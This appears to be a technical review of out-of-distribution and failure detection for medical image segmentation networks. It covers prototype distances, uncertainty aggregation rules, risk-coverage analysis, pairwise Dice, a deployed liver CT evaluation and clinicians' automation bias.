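The first two datasets contain hyperspectral images, which record many more colour bands than an ordinary camera does. The third contains ordinary colour images from keyhole surgery, and none of the three scores worked well on it. These AUROC values also differ slightly from the usual kind. An accepted pixel counts as correct only if its class is right, so confusing two known organs also lowers the AUROC.

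Temperature scaling helped greatly on the pig organs, but part of the gain may come from how the researchers measured the AUROC. They report that even a threshold of 0.99 rejected few pixels with ordinary softmax. If they tested no higher thresholds, part of the curve was missing and the AUROC for ordinary softmax came out too low. Dividing the logits by 10 spreads the probabilities out, which would avoid this problem even if it barely changed the ranking of the pixels.

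The test also leaves out the margins of organs, the hardest part of an image, because the annotators of the pig dataset labelled only representative regions. Softmax confidence is lowest at these margins, so a score could have a high AUROC on labelled pixels and still reject every organ border. Wang and colleagues found cases in which the network did well on the labelled pixels but segmented the complete image relatively poorly.

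### Label trees

The same group extended this approach to brain surgery in *Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* (Wang, MacCormac and colleagues, 2026). Their dataset has 22,829 labelled hyperspectral frames from 45 patients, with 107 tissue and object types. Neurosurgeons arranged the types in a tree, with broad categories such as normal tissue, abnormal tissue and surgical equipment at the top.

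One of the study's losses makes a mistake more costly the further apart the two classes are in the tree. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $M_{k,y}$ is its distance from the correct class $y$, the loss is

$$W = \sum_k p_k M_{k,y}$$

Suppose the correct class is one type of normal tissue, another normal type is 2 steps away and a tumour is 4 steps away. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a loss of $0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.0$. Swapping the last two probabilities raises the loss to 1.4. Cross-entropy is 0.51 in both cases because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. Because the tree loss performed poorly alone, the researchers add it to cross-entropy.

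The software adds up the probabilities within each top-level category and rejects a pixel as unfamiliar if no category's total exceeds the threshold. The total for normal tissue can therefore be high even when the network splits the probability among several types of normal tissue.

| Training | F1 without rejection | F1 with rejection | True positive rate without rejection | True positive rate with rejection |
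|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on individual classes | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Cross-entropy on top-level categories | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Cross-entropy plus tree loss | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

F1 is calculated like the Dice score, here for each top-level category and then averaged. The apparently large gains from rejection don't measure how well the method finds unfamiliar tissue, because all the scored pixels belonged to known classes and the researchers held out none of those classes. The true positive rate is the share of a category's pixels that the network labels correctly. Rejecting pixels could not raise this rate if they still counted as misses, so the calculation must leave them out. The results show that the network was less confident about many of its mistakes on known tissue, but not whether it would reject an unfamiliar object.

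The study also trained networks to divide 3D brain MRI scans into regions, but it did not test those networks on unfamiliar input. Its results on rejection therefore concern pixels in surgical images, not voxels in scans.

### Distance to the nearest class

Cho, Park and Choo (2023) combined feature distances with a finer map in *Training Auxiliary Prototypical Classifiers for Explainable Anomaly Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*. Like Woodland and colleagues, they argue that a single normal distribution does not fit the features well. Their reason is that different tissues form separate clusters.

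Their add-on learns a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class, including background. At each position in the encoder's feature map, it measures the Mahalanobis distance to every prototype and keeps the smallest. The sum of these distances is the image's OOD score. The add-on trains together with the segmentation network, using altered training images as examples of unfamiliar input. The alterations include turning the image upside down, swapping patches and deforming the anatomy.

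Cho and colleagues tested it slice by slice on real shifts in heart and prostate MRI. The table compares its AUROC with that of an ensemble's entropy, averaged over the predicted structures.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ensemble | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, scanner maker A | Heart, maker B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Heart, scanner maker B | Heart, maker A | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Heart, scanner maker A | Heart, makers C and D | 0.61 | 0.83 |
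| Heart, scanner maker A | Heart from another viewing angle | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Prostate | Prostate, other dataset | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Prostate | Heart, maker A | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The prototypes did better in every row, and the Dice scores on familiar images stayed about the same. A network trained on maker B's scans easily identified maker A's as unfamiliar, but one trained on maker A's scans did little better than chance at identifying maker B's.

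These figures measure how well the method detects unfamiliar images. The only evidence for localisation is a set of example maps, with no score for how well the highlighted regions match unfamiliar ones. The maps are also fairly coarse. If the encoder halves the image's width and height four times, as in the standard U-Net, a slice of 224 by 224 pixels gives a map of 14 by 14 values. Each value covers a block of heart tissue about 1 cm wide, so the map could not outline a thin stent.

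Cho and colleagues argue that medical segmentation mainly needs a score for the whole image, because scans should contain a fixed set of anatomical structures. That is reasonable when an image was taken from the wrong angle, but not when a scan is ordinary except for an implant.

A medical expert who reviewed the maps found that many of the flagged slices came from the tip of the heart or the base of the prostate. These slices make up a small share of the training data and often contain irregular structures. A clinician therefore can't assume that a highlighted region marks a foreign object or a disease, because it can be a normal part of the organ.

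## Does an out-of-distribution flag mean the segmentation is wrong?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) flag doesn't necessarily mean the segmentation is wrong. A network can outline an organ well on an unfamiliar scan and badly on a familiar one, so OOD detection and failure detection (finding bad outlines) are separate tasks. The table gives a clinical example of each combination. The prostate figures come from Joham and colleagues, who trained nnU-Nets on MRI scans from one hospital and tested them on scans from others. *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data* (Zenk, 2025) describes the kidney case.

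| | Good outline | Bad outline |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scan | Prostate MRI from the training hospital, with a coil on the body surface (mean Dice 0.93) | Kidney CT from the same collection as the training scans, with an extra "kidney" in the output (Dice 0.38) |
| Shifted scan | Prostate MRI from a second hospital, with a coil inside the rectum at 1.5 tesla (mean Dice 0.89) | Prostate MRI from a third hospital, with a coil inside the rectum at 3 tesla (mean Dice 0.18) |

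The training hospital used no rectal coils, so all 24 scans from the other two hospitals (12 each) are out of distribution. A detector that responded to the coil would correctly flag all 24 as unfamiliar, but about half of them have good outlines. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan argue that this kind of oversensitivity limits the practical use of many OOD detectors. Nothing in the kidney scan would trigger the same detector.

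### Turning an uncertainty map into one score

Both tasks usually need one number per scan, and how the pixel uncertainties are combined can determine whether that number reflects an error. For example, suppose two slices each have 10,000 pixels, with uncertainty measured from 0 to 1. In the first, the network outlines a large organ correctly, with an uncertainty of 0.5 at the 400 border pixels and 0.01 elsewhere. In the second, the organ is smaller, with 200 border pixels at 0.5, but the network misses a tumour of 10 by 10 pixels, where the uncertainty is 0.9.

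| Aggregation rule | Large organ, correct outline | Small organ, missed tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the slice | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Mean without borders | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Worst patch of 10 by 10 pixels | about 0.2 | 0.90 |

Mean uncertainty is slightly lower for the slice with the missed tumour, because the large organ's longer border adds more uncertainty than the tumour does. Leaving out the borders ranks the slices correctly, but it can't detect a segmentation whose only error is a misplaced border. The worst patch's score separates the slices most clearly here, although it would be the same for one missed tumour as for five.

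*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) points out that an uncertainty score averaged over all pixels above a threshold can fall when every pixel becomes more uncertain. Suppose one pixel has an uncertainty of 0.8, eight have 0.65, and the threshold is 0.7. Only the first pixel counts, so the score is 0.8. If all nine values rise by 0.1, they all count and the score drops to 0.77. Averaging the most uncertain 10% of pixels avoids this, but the score then depends on how much empty background the image contains.

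A developer can also train the rule. Zenk and colleagues trained a random forest to estimate the Dice score from five numbers per scan: the mean confidence in the predicted structure, in the background and along the border, the size of the structure, and the number of separate pieces. It usually did as well as or better than a forest that used many more texture and shape features.

None of these rules measures how the uncertainty is arranged, so Guarino and colleagues proposed some that do. One uses Moran's I, a statistic that is high where neighbouring pixels have similar values. If $u_i$ is the uncertainty of pixel $i$ and $w_i$ is the value of Moran's I in the 3 by 3 window around it, with negative values set to zero, the score is

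$$\frac{\sum_i u_i w_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

Suppose ten pixels have an uncertainty of 0.8 and the others have none. If eight of them lie in a cluster with $w = 0.9$ and two are scattered with $w = 0.1$, the score is 0.74. If two are clustered and eight scattered, the score falls to 0.26, although the mean uncertainty is the same. Two variants replace Moran's I with the density of edges or the variety of values in the window.

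Such a ratio describes the pattern of uncertainty but largely ignores the amount, so Guarino and colleagues also combined several rules. They calculated all the scores for a set of familiar images, fitted a mixture of normal distributions to those scores, and treated an unusual combination as a warning. This method needs a large and representative set of familiar images.

They compared the rules in ten tests, using uncertainty maps from dropout. For OOD detection, averaging over the whole image did about as well as guessing in six of the ten. The combined rule did well, as did separate averages for each predicted class except the background. For failure detection, the best rule averaged only the most uncertain pixels, taking as many as the network had labelled as foreground. For example, if the network labels 5% of an image as organ, the rule averages the most uncertain 5% of pixels.

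One class average, which gives larger classes more weight, was among the best for OOD detection but poor for failure detection, because many errors were in small objects. On microscope images of tissue, the combined rule had trouble recognising images from a new medical centre but was good at finding bad segmentations. The images with the most unusual uncertainty were the badly segmented ones, whichever centre they came from.

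Only two of the ten tests used radiology scans, both of lung nodules, so the exact ranking may not hold for CT and MRI in general. In one of them, the mean separated malignant from benign nodules very well. Malignant nodules tend to be larger, so the mean's bias towards large objects helped.

### Selective risk and coverage

To test failure detection, researchers could label each outline a success or a failure and calculate an AUROC, but they would have to choose a cut-off for failure. Hémon and colleagues used a Dice score of 0.7. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) counts an outline as failed if its Dice score is below 0.82 or its 95th-percentile surface distance from the reference is above 2.5 mm.

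Zenk and colleagues recommend risk-coverage analysis, which works without a cut-off. The risk $r_i$ of scan $i$ is one minus its Dice score. The system accepts the scans whose confidence $\kappa_i$ is at least $\tau$ and sends the others for review. Coverage is the share of scans it accepts, and selective risk is their average risk:

$$C(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : \kappa_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,\kappa_i \ge \tau} r_i}{\#\{i : \kappa_i \ge \tau\}}$$

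Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. The table shows this calculation for an example from Zenk and colleagues, with four scans whose risks are 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72.

| Risks, most confident scan first | 1 accepted | 2 accepted | 3 accepted | 4 accepted | AURC |
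|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.505 | 0.335 |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.70, 0.72 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.505 | 0.435 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.72, 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.440 | 0.505 | 0.336 |

The first row is the best possible order, and a random order would have an AURC of 0.505 on average. Each of the other rows swaps two neighbouring scans. A rank correlation would be 0.8 for both, but the first swap does far more harm because it makes the system most confident about an outline with a Dice score of only 0.5, while the second swaps two outlines that are almost equally bad.

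Suppose each of the 24 scans with a rectal coil has its hospital's mean Dice score. A detector that scored all 24 equally would have an AURC of about 0.47. One that ranked the hospital with good outlines first would halve this to 0.23, even though it would be no better at recognising unfamiliar scans.

AURC also improves when the outlines improve. Zenk and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a hospital uses the network and its confidence score together. To compare only the rankings, researchers subtract the AURC of the best possible ranking. The difference, called excess AURC, is 0.100 for the first swap in the table and 0.002 for the second.

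### Pairwise Dice

When several networks segment a scan, their outlines can be compared directly, without an uncertainty map. Pairwise Dice is the average Dice score over all pairs of the $M$ predicted masks $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_M$:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{Dice}(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)$$

Five networks give ten pairs. If three networks have pairwise scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the confidence is their mean, 0.7. When there are several structures, Zenk and colleagues first average the Dice scores over the structures.

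Pixels that every network labels as background do not enter the Dice formula, so they don't affect the score. If two networks mark the same 400 pixels and one marks 100 more, their Dice score is 0.89 whether the image has 10,000 pixels or a million, but the share of pixels on which they disagree falls from 1% to 0.01%.

### Which scores find bad outlines?

Zenk and colleagues' 2025 benchmark compares these approaches on six datasets, five of which include shifted test scans. The brain slices have artificial corruptions, and the brain tumour test scans include more low-grade tumours than the training set. The heart, Covid-19 and prostate test sets also include scans from scanner makers or institutions absent from training. The kidney tumour CT scans have no deliberate shift, but the network still fails on some of them.

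The table shows the AURC, averaged over five training runs. "Quality regression" is a separate network that estimates the Dice score from the image and the outline. "Mahalanobis distance" is González and colleagues' feature-distance detector.

| Confidence score | Brain slices | Brain tumour | Heart | Kidney tumour | Covid-19 | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, mean entropy | 0.151 | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.365 | 0.273 |
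| One network, Mahalanobis distance | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| Dropout, pairwise Dice | 0.081 | 0.113 | 0.128 | 0.089 | 0.251 | 0.248 |
| Five networks, mean entropy | 0.089 | 0.166 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.331 | 0.234 |
| Five networks, worst patch | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.353 | 0.233 |
| Five networks, forest on five features | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.254 | 0.365 |
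| Five networks, quality regression | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.298 | 0.302 |
| Five networks, pairwise Dice | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.240 | 0.230 |

Pairwise Dice between five networks was the best score on every dataset. The five networks together produce better outlines, which explains part of this score's lead over the single network, but not its lead over other scores from the same five networks. On Covid-19 scans, replacing mean entropy with pairwise Dice lowered the AURC from 0.331 to 0.240, which means that the Dice score of the accepted outlines, averaged over all coverage levels, was 0.09 higher. On the prostate scans, the two scores performed about equally well.

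Pairwise Dice with dropout came close and needed only one trained network. The worst-patch rule, which worked well in the example with the missed tumour, was worse than the mean on Covid-19 scans. The forest and the quality regression did well on most datasets but failed on the prostate, probably because it had only 26 training scans. Zenk also cut the heart training set from 152 scans to eight. Pairwise Dice stayed close to the best possible order, while the forest, the quality regression and the Mahalanobis distance all fell behind the mean entropy of a single network.

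The Mahalanobis distance had a worse AURC than pairwise Dice on every dataset. But when Zenk and colleagues used the same scores to separate familiar from shifted scans, the distance performed best on most datasets and pairwise Dice did much worse. A new scanner can raise the distance for both good and bad segmentations. The five networks may still agree on the good ones, which makes pairwise Dice worse at OOD detection but better at failure detection.

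The distance can still indicate errors. On the Covid-19 scans, it sometimes ranked first when Zenk and colleagues measured risk by surface distance instead of overlap. In their test on heart ultrasound images without a deliberate shift, it came second, with an AURC of 0.139 against 0.136 for pairwise Dice. The bad outlines in that dataset may have come from unusual images.

The best uncertainty measure can also depend on the task. In Smith and Ferrie's experiments, mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar objects in driving images, but predictive entropy was better at finding failures when the network had to separate individual objects.

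### When all the networks make the same error

In the kidney case from the first table, five networks marked an additional kidney and masses outside the kidneys. They agreed closely with each other, with a pairwise Dice score of 0.92, but their Dice score against the expert's outline was 0.38. This is a silent failure because a system that relied on their agreement would have accepted the scan.

On a prostate scan with a rectal coil, by contrast, the five outlines differed widely. Their pairwise Dice was 0.17 and the true Dice score was 0.04, so the failure was easy to detect. A Covid-19 scan fell between these extremes, with a pairwise Dice of 0.75 and a true score of 0.39. Pairwise Dice tends to overestimate the true score. This is harmless if the scans are still ranked correctly, but pairwise Dice would have ranked the kidney scan among the safest.

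Zenk chose these scans to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common shared errors are. However, all six datasets included some scans with a high pairwise Dice score but a low true one.

Networks with different designs may share fewer errors. Hémon and colleagues used disagreement between their 2.5D and 3D networks inside each structure as a warning. On CT, this detected the 2.5D network's failures with an AUROC of 0.92, almost the same as the 0.93 from five networks of one design. For the 3D network's failures, the two-network comparison was weaker, at 0.88 against 0.94. The 3D network was more accurate, so disagreement may often have meant that the 2.5D network was wrong.

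### Ranking scans or ranking hospitals

Many hospitals use software that returns an outline but gives no access to the network behind it. Joham and colleagues designed two failure scores for this situation. Both use the Mahalanobis distance to training cases with expert outlines, but compute it from the predicted outline instead of the segmentation network's features.

The shape score uses measurements such as sphericity, flatness and maximum diameter. The other score uses DINOv3, a foundation model trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. The software shades the predicted region on each slice in transparent orange, and DINOv3 turns each small patch of the slice into a list of features. The score averages these features, giving more weight to patches that the shaded region covers more fully.

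Joham and colleagues compared both with an older method, atlas-based reverse classification accuracy. This method aligns the new scan with each training scan, transfers the predicted outline onto it, and measures the Dice score against that scan's expert outline. The highest score is the confidence. The table gives the excess AURC, first with all hospitals or datasets pooled into one ranking, then as the average of the separate values for each.

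| Score | Prostate, pooled | Prostate, separate | Hippocampus, pooled | Hippocampus, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the outline | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| DINOv3 with the outline | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| DINOv3, whole image only | 0.066 | 0.073 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Alignment with training scans | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

The shape score looks much better than DINOv3 with the outline in the pooled prostate ranking, but the two are about equal within individual hospitals. Joham and colleagues conclude that pooling favors scores that rank hospitals by difficulty, even if they don't separate good outlines from bad ones within a hospital.

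Suppose, for example, that hospital A has two scans with risks of 0.05 and 0.15, and hospital B has two with risks of 0.60 and 0.90. A detector is more confident about both of A's scans than about either of B's, but ranks each hospital's two scans in the wrong order. Its pooled AURC is 0.26, compared with 0.21 for a perfect order and 0.43 for a random one. It therefore seems to achieve about three quarters of the possible improvement over random order, although it would mislead the staff at either hospital.

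A central service that checks scans from many hospitals benefits from a pooled ranking, which helps it see which hospital has the most failures, but a hospital that checks only its own scans needs the separate ranking. Pooling also gives large groups more weight, and in the hippocampus test one dataset supplied 270 of the 320 cases.

The Zenk benchmark also pools its test scans, so some of its scores may have done better because they differ between institutions. This is unlikely to explain why pairwise Dice came first. The Mahalanobis distance separated shifted groups better but had a worse AURC, and pairwise Dice also came first on the kidney scans, which had no deliberate shift. In Joham and colleagues' separate prostate ranking, pairwise Dice had an excess AURC of 0.037, not significantly different from those of their own two scores. With only 12 to 30 scans per hospital, that test could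 not have detected a small difference. On the hippocampus, pairwise Dice did significantly better than the shape score.

Joham and colleagues tested only two organs, each with a fairly consistent shape. A tumour can have almost any shape, so an unusual outline would be weaker evidence of an error. The shape measurements also don't include position, so a prostate-shaped outline in the wrong place could go unflagged.

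### Does the scan's appearance change the outline?

A feature distance measures whether a scan looks unusual, but not whether its appearance affects the predicted outline. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) tests this effect directly on gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The method gives a scan's features the overall statistics of a training scan and measures how much the predicted tumour changes.

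At five levels of the network, the software calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each feature channel. It then replaces them with the values $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ from a training scan:

$$\tilde F = \sigma'\,\frac{F - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a voxel with a value of 9 is two standard deviations above the mean. Rescaling the channel to a training mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5 changes that value to 2, which is still two standard deviations above the mean. The channel's level and contrast therefore change, but its spatial pattern stays the same.

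The decoder produces a new outline from the altered features. The software repeats this with four training scans, compares each new outline with the original, and uses one minus the average Dice score as the warning. Two empty masks count as perfect agreement, so a tumour that the network misses every time gets no warning.

Le and colleagues trained networks on one of two glioma collections, BraTS and UTSW, and tested them on both. They counted the worst 20% of segmentations in each test as failures. The table gives the AUROC for detecting them.

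| Score | BraTS to BraTS | BraTS to UTSW | UTSW to BraTS | UTSW to UTSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy inside the predicted tumour | 0.871 | 0.807 | 0.760 | 0.905 |
| Disagreement between three networks | 0.930 | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.852 |
| Replaced statistics | 0.932 | 0.893 | 0.842 | 0.826 |
| Replaced statistics plus entropy | 0.923 | 0.895 | 0.826 | 0.920 |

Replacing the statistics helped most on both shifted tests, and entropy did worst. Entropy did better when the test data also came from the UTSW collection. Combining entropy with replaced statistics gave the highest average AUROC, 0.891, compared with 0.872 for three networks.

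The combined score's advantage over three networks is uncertain. In the largest test, with 357 UTSW patients, the three networks did slightly better. The other tests had only 71 or 74 patients, so each had about 15 failures. Le and colleagues also chose the combined score on the same datasets and say that it needs an independent test. It avoids training two extra networks, but with four replacements it takes 1.51 seconds per scan, compared with 1.06 for three networks. With one replacement it takes 0.72 seconds and is only slightly less accurate on shifted scans.

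The replaced statistics also contain information about the disease. Le and colleagues could predict tumour grade from them almost as well as from the rest of the features, so a changed outline does not prove that the scanner or protocol caused the problem.

They also trained networks to keep their outlines stable when the statistics change. This did not consistently improve the outlines, and it made the warning less effective. A network trained this way may repeat the same wrong outline whatever the scan looks like.

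## What does this mean for the safety of patients?

A silent failure becomes dangerous when someone uses the wrong outline without noticing the error. The risk depends on how carefully people check outlines and how well an automatic score identifies the bad ones.

### How a wrong outline reaches a patient

In radiotherapy, if the outline misses part of a tumour, that part may receive too little radiation. If the outline misses part of a healthy organ, the planning software doesn't protect that part. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) points out that an organ outline that is too large can also do harm, because planners may then compromise the dose to the tumour.

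*Near-miss Event in Lung Cancer Radiation Therapy Because of a Random Outlier* (Cilla, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes an error that nearly harmed a patient. The outline of a lung tumour included a stray piece very far from the tumour, and automated planning software used the whole outline. Peer review missed the stray piece, and staff found it only when they checked the dose before treatment. They made a new plan in time. Manual and automated outlines can both contain such pieces, so the case is mainly evidence that automated planning can carry an outlining error into the treatment plan. nnU-Net can remove stray pieces by keeping only the largest connected part of an outline, but this doesn't remove errors that are attached to the organ.

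*In-depth analysis of failure rates and -modes in auto-segmentation of the esophagus* (Thorsen, Knap and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 months of monitoring a network in clinical use at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark. Its developers had used CT scans with contrast agent, but the hospital also ran it on scans without contrast. The network failed on 53 of 402 lung cancer patients, and failures were significantly more common without contrast. The main cause overall was abnormal anatomy, such as a large hernia that pushes the stomach into the chest. The researchers identified failures by comparing the network's outlines with the clinicians' corrected versions, so their count leaves out any errors the clinicians missed.

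When doctors need only a volume, they may never look at the outline. Suppose surgeons plan to leave 450 ml of a 1,500 ml liver in place, or 30%. If the network misses 200 ml of the part they will remove, the calculated share rises to 35%, and the operation looks safer than it is. One of the IMPACT-Seg networks made a larger error with low entropy, measuring a kidney at 416 ml instead of 96 ml.

Large research projects may segment thousands of scans without anyone checking each outline. Fully automated radiotherapy planning still includes human review, but Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* that automation adds new risks, such as a user entering the wrong prescription at the start.

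### A test on a deployed liver network

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether automatic scores can find the failures of a network already deployed at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The network, an nnU-Net, had a mean Dice score of 0.97 in an earlier evaluation. The study used routine CT scans of 400 of the centre's patients and scans of 100 patients from 69 sites in seven countries.

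The routine scans had no expert outlines, so two radiologists and a postdoctoral researcher rated each of the network's outlines from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or below meant that the outline needed major edits, and an outline counted as a failure if at least two of the three gave it such a rating. The network failed on 13 internal scans and five external ones. Most often, it missed part of an enlarged left lobe of the liver. Other failures involved multiple cysts or metastases, or a distended stomach.

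The researchers compared six failure scores. One was pairwise Dice, which measures how well the outlines from nnU-Net's five cross-validation networks overlap. They also introduced pairwise surface Dice, which measures how much of two outlines' surfaces lies within 2 mm of each other. For example, if two outlines of a spherical 1.5-litre liver differ by 5 mm over a tenth of the surface, the difference in volume is only about 32 ml. The ordinary Dice score is therefore 0.99, but the surface Dice score is about 0.90.

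The table gives the results at thresholds the researchers had set using 400 other patients. The false alarm counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Score | Internal: failures caught (of 13) | Internal: false alarms (of 387) | Internal AUROC | External: failures caught (of 5) | External: false alarms (of 95) | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 7 | 77 | 0.64 | 2 | 46 | 0.60 |
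| Softmax after temperature scaling | 2 | 14 | 0.56 | 1 | 16 | 0.47 |
| Energy | 4 | 58 | 0.55 | 0 | 38 | 0.37 |
| Five-network uncertainty | 10 | 143 | 0.78 | 5 | 44 | 0.97 |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 | 89 | 0.91 | 5 | 23 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 | 46 | 0.97 | 5 | 22 | 1.00 |

Maximum softmax missed six of the 13 internal failures, even though it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the good outlines. Pairwise surface Dice caught all 13 failures with fewer false alarms. Computing it adds little work because nnU-Net already runs all five networks to produce its outline.

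Softmax can still help a reviewer find the error in an outline they already know is wrong. On one scan with extensive metastases, uncertainty maps from softmax and from the five networks both highlighted areas that the network had missed. One scan doesn't show how often such maps point to the error.

### What do the false alarms cost?

Pairwise surface Dice had a specificity of 88% on the internal scans, so it wrongly flagged 12% of the 387 good outlines, or about 46. A clinician would have to review these and the 13 real failures, about 59 scans in total. Only 22% of those scans would contain a failure, but reviewing them is still much less work than reviewing all 400.

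The share of real failures among the alarms falls as the network improves. If $s$ is the share of failures that the detector catches, $c$ is its specificity and $\pi$ is the share of outlines that fail, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

With a sensitivity of $s = 1$, a specificity of $c = 0.88$ and a failure rate of 1%, the probability that an alarm is correct is 0.08. Twelve out of 13 alarms would then be false, and staff might start to dismiss them.

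The choice of score matters most if nobody reviews the scans it doesn't flag. If the rates from the internal test held in a research project with 10,000 scans, about 325 outlines would be wrong. Pairwise surface Dice would flag about 1,490 scans for review and miss none of the failures, while maximum softmax would flag about 2,110 and leave 150 wrong outlines in the data.

These projections assume that the detector catches every failure, and 13 cases are too few to establish that. Bennett and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for its sensitivity. The interval has no width because they calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same scans, and if the detector caught all 13 failures, every sample will also show perfect detection. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00, so the detector might miss up to a quarter of failures. Its sensitivity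 was also not significantly better than that of ordinary pairwise Dice, although its AUROC and balanced accuracy were.

The failures in the test data may also have been easier to detect than those in the group used to set the thresholds. In that group, a single radiologist judged 52 of 400 outlines (13%) to have failed. The same radiologist failed 10% of the internal test outlines, but only 3% failed by majority vote, presumably the clearest cases. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise Youden's $J$, the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines flagged. For pairwise surface Dice, $J$ was 0.64 in the threshold group and 0.88 in the internal test. If the detector also wrongly flagged 12% of good outlines in the threshold group, it caught only 76% of the failures there and missed about 12 of the 52.

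Youden's $J$ weights the rates of missed failures and false alarms equally. A hospital that considers a missed failure much worse could choose a stricter threshold and accept more reviews.

The external results show that a threshold may not transfer to other hospitals. Pairwise surface Dice had an AUROC of 1.00 in the external data, so some threshold would have separated the five failures from the good outlines almost perfectly. But the threshold from Houston wrongly flagged 23% of the good outlines, almost twice the internal rate. It flagged any scan with an average surface Dice below 0.9967, so even small, harmless differences between networks could trigger a flag.

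Bennett and colleagues warn that an update to the network can make the old threshold unsuitable, so a hospital might have to set a new one after each update. This requires examples of failures, which are rare when a network works well. At a failure rate of 3.25%, staff would have to review about 1,500 scans to find 50 failures.

### How do clinicians use uncertainty maps?

An uncertainty map could help clinicians focus on the parts of an outline that are most likely to be wrong. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*. Four experienced oncologists corrected nnU-Net outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again with a coloured map of how much ten networks' softmax outputs varied at each voxel.

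Three oncologists worked faster with the uncertainty map, saving a median of 0.7 to 2 minutes per patient. The fourth estimated the same time for both sessions. The clearest change was that the oncologists edited half as many prostate voxels in areas of low uncertainty, although the researchers had expected them to focus on areas of high uncertainty. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend.

Leaving low-uncertainty areas alone saves time if those areas are correct, as they mostly were in this study. The networks were trained on scans from the same hospital, and the median Dice score between their outlines and the oncologists' first corrections was at least 0.97. But a silent failure also has low uncertainty. If five networks all mistook a stent for liver, the map would show low uncertainty there, and the clinician would be more likely to accept the mistake. The study did not include such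 a case, because the researchers selected patients from a single hospital who had no metal hip implants. Oncologists in the study also warned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

The session with the map always came second, so some of the change may come from repetition. Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* by providing a map with half the outlines in each of two sessions. Six clinicians edited outlines for ten patients. The researchers used one expert's outline to simulate the network's output, and the differences between five experts' outlines as the uncertainty map.

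The maps made almost no difference to editing time. The European radiotherapy society's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026) gives a median of 4.2 minutes per patient with the map and 4.1 without it. But the median fell from 6.2 minutes in the first session to 3.4 in the second, a larger saving than any in the prostate study, and the amount of editing also fell. Repetition could therefore explain the time saving that Rogowski and colleagues attributed to the map, although it doesn't explain why only the prostate edits clearly declined.

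The clinicians in the rectal cancer study had little trust in the uncertainty maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. Both studies used good outlines, so neither shows whether a map would help someone find a serious error on an unfamiliar scan.

### Why a human check may leave part of the error

Automation bias is the tendency of people reviewing a computer's output to accept it despite evidence that it is wrong. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on outlines.

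Thirteen physicians corrected target outlines for bladder cancer on cone-beam CT scans. They saw each case in three sessions, each time starting from a different algorithm's outline without knowing which algorithm had produced it. The researchers then examined 13 small areas where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks, such as bone, showed the correct position.

The choice of algorithm affected the final outlines because physicians did not fully correct them. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was further from the correct position before editing was still further away afterwards. On average, 70% of the error remained. The most thorough physician left 43% of the error, while the least thorough did not reduce it on average. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left somewhat less error than those with less experience.

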